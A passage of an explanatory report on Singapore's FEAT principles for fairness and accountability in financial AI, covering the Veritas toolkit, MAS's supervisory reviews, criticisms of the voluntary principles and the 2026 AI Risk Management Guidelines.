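Two more cases came out at the same time. Swiss Re assessed the transparency of its underwriting model, and Google applied the methods to the system that detects fraudulent payments on Google Pay in India. MAS also worked with the software suppliers IBM and SAS to build the toolkit into their products, which could bring it to firms that wouldn't download it themselves.

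Version 2.0.1 of the Veritas toolkit corrected the formulas for three fairness ratios, according to the release notes in Safety CLI's *Veritastool*, so any firm that had relied on those ratios would have needed to recalculate them. Developers later converted the toolkit into a plug-in for AI Verify, a Singapore framework for testing AI in any industry. AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* lists among its functions finding the variables that contribute most to a bias and applying methods to reduce it.

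The pilots show that firms can fit the method into their ordinary work. But Veritas members volunteered, and many are large international groups with their own data science teams. A small insurer or lender might find the assessment much harder. Membership figures do not show how many firms outside the consortium have tried it.

### MAS's review of selected firms

As the firms' supervisor, MAS also reviewed practice at a selected group of banks and insurers. The review took place in 2021, according to the consultancy Deloitte, and MAS published its observations on 30 June 2022. It covered only four of the 14 principles, those on fairness. This may be because in 2021 the consortium had published a method only for fairness.

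MAS reviewed firms' policies and governance frameworks, and then how well firms applied them in real uses of AI. Waystone's *Regulatory Updates June 2022* (2022) says the resulting paper contains recommendations, good practices and illustrative examples. Checking real systems matters because a bank can have a good fairness policy that its developers ignore. Checking them also makes the review better evidence of everyday practice than the Veritas case studies, most of which used artificial data or described hypothetical firms.

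DataGuidance's *Singapore* reports that MAS recommended, among other things, that firms consider the scope and materiality of their AI models and develop "a calibrated approach" to fairness assessments. The Veritas method likewise matches the depth of an assessment to the risk. MAS may have recommended this because some firms were treating all their models alike or had not decided which ones to assess, but it could equally have been passing on what the better firms already did.

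Neither Waystone's nor DataGuidance's summary of the review gives the number of firms examined or the number that fell short, so readers cannot tell from them whether good practice was common even among the firms MAS selected. Those firms may also have been atypical, because a supervisor often starts with the largest institutions or the heaviest users of a technology.

The review also covered firms' practices rather than the effects on their customers. A bank could assess its lending model carefully and still refuse creditworthy freelancers too often. To find out whether customers fared better, MAS would need other evidence, such as approval and error rates before and after a firm adopted the method, or how many appeals succeeded.

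MAS described its work on AI in the sector as "ongoing" when it published the review, according to IAPP's *Singapore financial regulator reviews AI fairness principles*. It later examined selected banks again, this time on how they managed AI models from development to monitoring, and published the good practices it observed in its *Information Paper on AI Risk Management* (2024).

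## Voluntary status, criticism and the 2026 guidelines

A firm can ignore the FEAT principles without breaking any rule, and MAS attached no penalty to them. MAS stated in the document that it did not intend the principles to be prescriptive, and that they do not replace existing law or a firm's own governance framework.

### What "voluntary" means for firms and customers

If the bank in the earlier example had refused to tell Mei why it turned her down, she could not have sued it for breaching Principle 13, and MAS could not have fined it for the breach. The bank would still have had to obey the law, so the Personal Data Protection Commission could have acted against it if it had collected her records illegally.

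A customer in the European Union would have been in a stronger position than one relying on the voluntary FEAT principles. PwC pointed out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people transparency rights similar to those in Principles 12 to 14. The regulation is law, and national authorities can fine firms that break it.

A voluntary code from MAS still carries more weight than one from a trade association, because MAS licenses and inspects financial firms. When it reviewed banks and insurers in 2021, it looked at how they applied the fairness principles. Compliance officers have a reason to follow the principles because MAS may ask about them. But this pressure is informal, and a firm cannot know how much a poor answer would count against it.

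Descriptions of the principles do not always make clear that they are voluntary. Gradient Institute's project page *Monetary Authority of Singapore* calls the properties in the principles "aspirational", and in the next sentence lists what the fairness principles "require" of an AI system. The two words are compatible, since a standard can set requirements that no one is obliged to meet, but a reader who saw only the second could mistake the principles for binding rules.

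### The reception in 2018

The trade press was friendly. WealthBriefing's *Singapore Pushes For Responsible Data, AI Use In Finance* (2018) joked that compliance staff had yet another acronym to think about. FinTech Futures' *Mirror, mirror on the wall, is Singapore's AI fairest of them all?* called the principles "a noble plan" and credited MAS with a good record of openness and innovation. It also quoted Hardoon, the drafting committee's co-chair from MAS, describing them as "a significant first step".

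Cleary Gottlieb's *Meet FEAT* (2018), a note the law firm published eight days after MAS released the principles, described them as "believed to be the first AIDA guidelines" from any central bank or financial regulator.

For AI, the claim seems to be right. PwC's paper of December 2018 listed eight recent steps towards responsible AI in the EU, Britain, the United States, China and Singapore, and none came from a financial regulator. The list covered national policies, so it could have missed guidance for a single sector, but the best-known comparable documents came later. The Dutch central bank published its principles for AI in finance in July 2019, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority followed in November.

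The claim is weaker for data analytics, the other half of AIDA. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. It covered the testing, approval and monitoring of banks' statistical models, including those used for lending. FEAT Principles 3, 4 and 7 address many of the same subjects. MAS added expectations about fairness, ethics and explanations to customers.

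PwC thought the principles could serve as "a rough blueprint of a yet to be designed regulatory framework" and that rules on AI might still be a few years away. It advised firms to start preparing and to commission detailed assessments of where they fell short.

PwC also sells such assessments. The same paper ends with a page of PwC services, including designing governance frameworks and testing AI models for bias, so PwC stood to gain if firms read the principles as an early warning of regulation. That is a reason to discount its forecast, but not so much its criticisms of the text, because anyone can check whether MAS defined "justified" or explained how an appeal should work.

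### Objections and replies

PwC complained that the principles do not define "justified", but no single definition would suit both lenders and insurers. The Veritas consortium also later gave firms a procedure for stating and testing their reasons.

The procedure still lets each firm decide whether a disparity is justified. Two banks could find the same gap in approval rates between freelancers and employees, and one could accept it while the other changed its model. Both would be following the principles. A freelancer choosing between them would not know which bank had applied the stricter test, because neither has to publish its reasons. MAS could have set a minimum requirement, such as a written record of each justification, while keeping this flexibility.

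The thin guidance on appeals is harder to defend. Lenders and insurers use very different models, but both handle appeals in much the same way. They receive the complaint, review the decision and answer the customer. MAS could have suggested a deadline, or a human reviewer for serious cases, without interfering with firms' models. In MAS's defence, firms could send these appeals through their existing complaints procedures, although complaints staff may not be able to judge whether a credit model is at fault.

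A more general objection is that a code without penalties has the least effect on the firms that need it most. A bank that already checks its models can easily adopt the principles, while a careless one can ignore them. The usual reply is that a voluntary code lets a regulator learn before it writes rules, and MAS did learn from Veritas and its own reviews. But this meant a long wait for customers of the careless firms.

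The principles have another limit, which appears only when many firms follow them at once. Among applicants who would have repaid, the hypothetical loan model in the previous section wrongly refused 30% of freelancers and 20% of employees. Suppose that five banks use models with the same error rates and that each bank can justify the difference between the two groups.

If the five models make their mistakes independently, the chance that every bank refuses the same reliable applicant is tiny:

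Freelancers: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243, or about 24 in 10,000

Employees: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000

Nearly everyone gets a loan somewhere. But if all five banks buy the same model from one supplier and run it on the same credit data, they refuse the same people, so 30% of reliable freelancers and 20% of employees cannot borrow from any of them. Computer scientists call such dependence on one model algorithmic monoculture.

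Each bank would measure a gap of 10 percentage points in both cases, so no bank could discover the problem by assessing its own model. Principle 8 makes each bank accountable for the model it bought, but only for that bank's own decisions. MAS supervises all five banks and could compare them even though the principles do not provide for it.

### From the review of banks to a consultation

After its 2024 review of how selected banks managed their AI models, MAS published a paper on good practice that other banks could choose to follow. It took a firmer step on 13 November 2025, when it opened a consultation on guidelines that would, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), set out its "supervisory expectations" for all financial institutions.

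A supervisory expectation is something a regulator tells firms it will look for when it examines them. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but MAS may consider how well a firm follows them when it judges how risky the firm is, so a bank that ignores them can expect closer supervision.

Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes the draft's four parts in more detail. The board and senior management would set up governance structures and encourage a culture of responsible use. Firms would keep an accurate and comprehensive inventory of every use of AI and assess the risks. The other two parts covered controls over a system's life cycle, from development to retirement, and the skills and capacity a firm needs.

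MAS published this draft for comment, which it does not appear to have done with the FEAT principles. Some of the responses are public. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and banks in Asia, wrote to MAS on 30 January, the day before the consultation closed. It strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers, markets and financial stability, and it wanted a framework based on principles, without undue compliance burdens.

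MAS later reported "strong support" from respondents for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, according to Benicia Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. ASIFMA had asked for this approach. It also leaves firms the most discretion, so their support is little evidence of how well it protects customers.

Lawyers expected the guidelines to require more work than the principles had. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters judged the draft generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but thought its controls were detailed enough to require "major compliance uplift exercises". Linklaters, like PwC, earns money from such exercises, but the expectation of more work is plausible because a bank that has never listed its AI systems would have to find them all before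 it could assess any of them.

### The MindForge toolkit

On 20 March 2026, before it had finished the guidelines, MAS released an AI risk management toolkit written with the Project MindForge consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners. According to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI (which produces text or images) and AI agents (which carry out tasks with some independence).

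The main part of the toolkit is a handbook on putting risk management into practice. Its four sections match those of the draft guidelines. A supplement records what individual firms learned from their own cases, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, a law firm's summary. The toolkit also includes a shorter handbook for executives. According to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, the consortium meant this shorter handbook to accompany the guidelines and help firms implement them.

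MAS had divided the work similarly with Veritas, when firms wrote the methods for applying existing principles. This time, firms wrote the handbook while MAS was still reviewing responses to the consultation. Firms could start preparing early, but the guidelines might still change. They also had more time than some lawyers expected. The law firm CNPLaw had predicted in *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions* that the guidelines would probably take effect early in 2026.

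### The 2026 Guidelines beside the principles

MAS issued the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations:

- strengthen oversight of AI risks, with clear accountabilities
- identify, assess and manage those risks across the AI life cycle
- manage the risks of AI from third parties
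- apply the guidelines in proportion to risk

Firms have a year before any of the guidelines' provisions take effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists 7 October 2027 as the effective date for oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for life cycle controls and capabilities.

| | FEAT principles | 2026 Guidelines |
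|---|---|---|
| Firms | Those offering financial products and services | All financial institutions |
| Technology | AI or data analytics, however simple | All forms of AI, including generative AI and agents |
| Uses | Decisions that affect a person or firm | Uses of AI throughout the institution |
| Main concern | Fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency | Managing the risks of AI |
| Status | Voluntary principles | Supervisory expectations |
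| Adjusted to | Materiality of the decision | Nature, scale and risk of the firm's AI use |
| Timing | Published November 2018, no deadline | October 2027 and October 2028 |

The 2026 guidelines cover many systems that the principles do not. For example, a bank's programmers might use an AI assistant to write software that makes no decisions about customers. The principles would not apply to the assistant, but the bank would have to manage the assistant's risks under the guidelines.

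The guidelines' expectations are not legal duties, though some reports make them sound stricter. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) says firms "must meet" them by 7 October 2027, but firms have another year for half of them. Benicia Tan reports that MAS wants each firm to assess how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of its AI use.

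The FEAT principles remain in place alongside the guidelines. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that MAS intended the draft guidelines to "complement" them, and CNPLaw called them the "conceptual foundation" for responsible AI, which MAS was now trying to put into practice. A scorecard simple enough to work out on paper counts as AI and data analytics (AIDA) under the principles but may not count as AI under the guidelines, so the principles could be the only one of the two documents that covers it.

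### Which of PwC's criticisms MAS has answered

MAS has made most progress on accountability inside the firm. In 2018 the consultancy PwC recommended that firms define who oversees AIDA-driven decisions, document all their AI models and include outside products in their controls. Versions of all three are now supervisory expectations. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm is accountable for AI in the services it delivers even when a third party developed or operates it. Principle 8 already included much the same responsibility for models, but MAS, as supervisor, has now told firms to expect questions about it.

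The inventories could also help with the problem of many banks relying on one model. If MAS collected them, it could see which firms use the same supplier and compare refusals across those firms. However, the guidelines make each firm responsible for managing its own risks, so MAS would have to collect the inventories and make the comparison itself.

There is less progress on what "justified" means. According to Felicia Tan's *MAS consults on guidelines for AI risk management*, the draft's controls included fairness, explainability and human oversight. A bank that follows such guidance should have a process for finding unfair outcomes and people responsible for that process, but it still has to decide for itself whether a 10-point gap between freelancers and employees is acceptable. Because life cycle controls belong to the later phase, firms have until October 2028 to put the process in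 place, almost ten years after MAS published the principles.

PwC was therefore right that MAS would go further, but the principles were a blueprint for only part of the guidelines. The guidelines develop Principles 7 to 9, on approval, responsibility and the board's awareness, much more than Principles 10 and 11, on customers' appeals. None of the four key expectations covers how a customer challenges a decision. If Mei applied for her loan after October 2028, her bank's directors would have clearer duties towards MAS, but her chance of a review would still depend on a voluntary principle.

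MAS plans further guidance and intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what firms need for AI agents, Benicia Tan reports. An agent that compares loans and applies for one on a customer's behalf makes several decisions in a row, perhaps using models from several firms. Under the principles, each firm answers for the models it uses, but a customer who ends up with the wrong loan may not know which firm to ask for an explanation.
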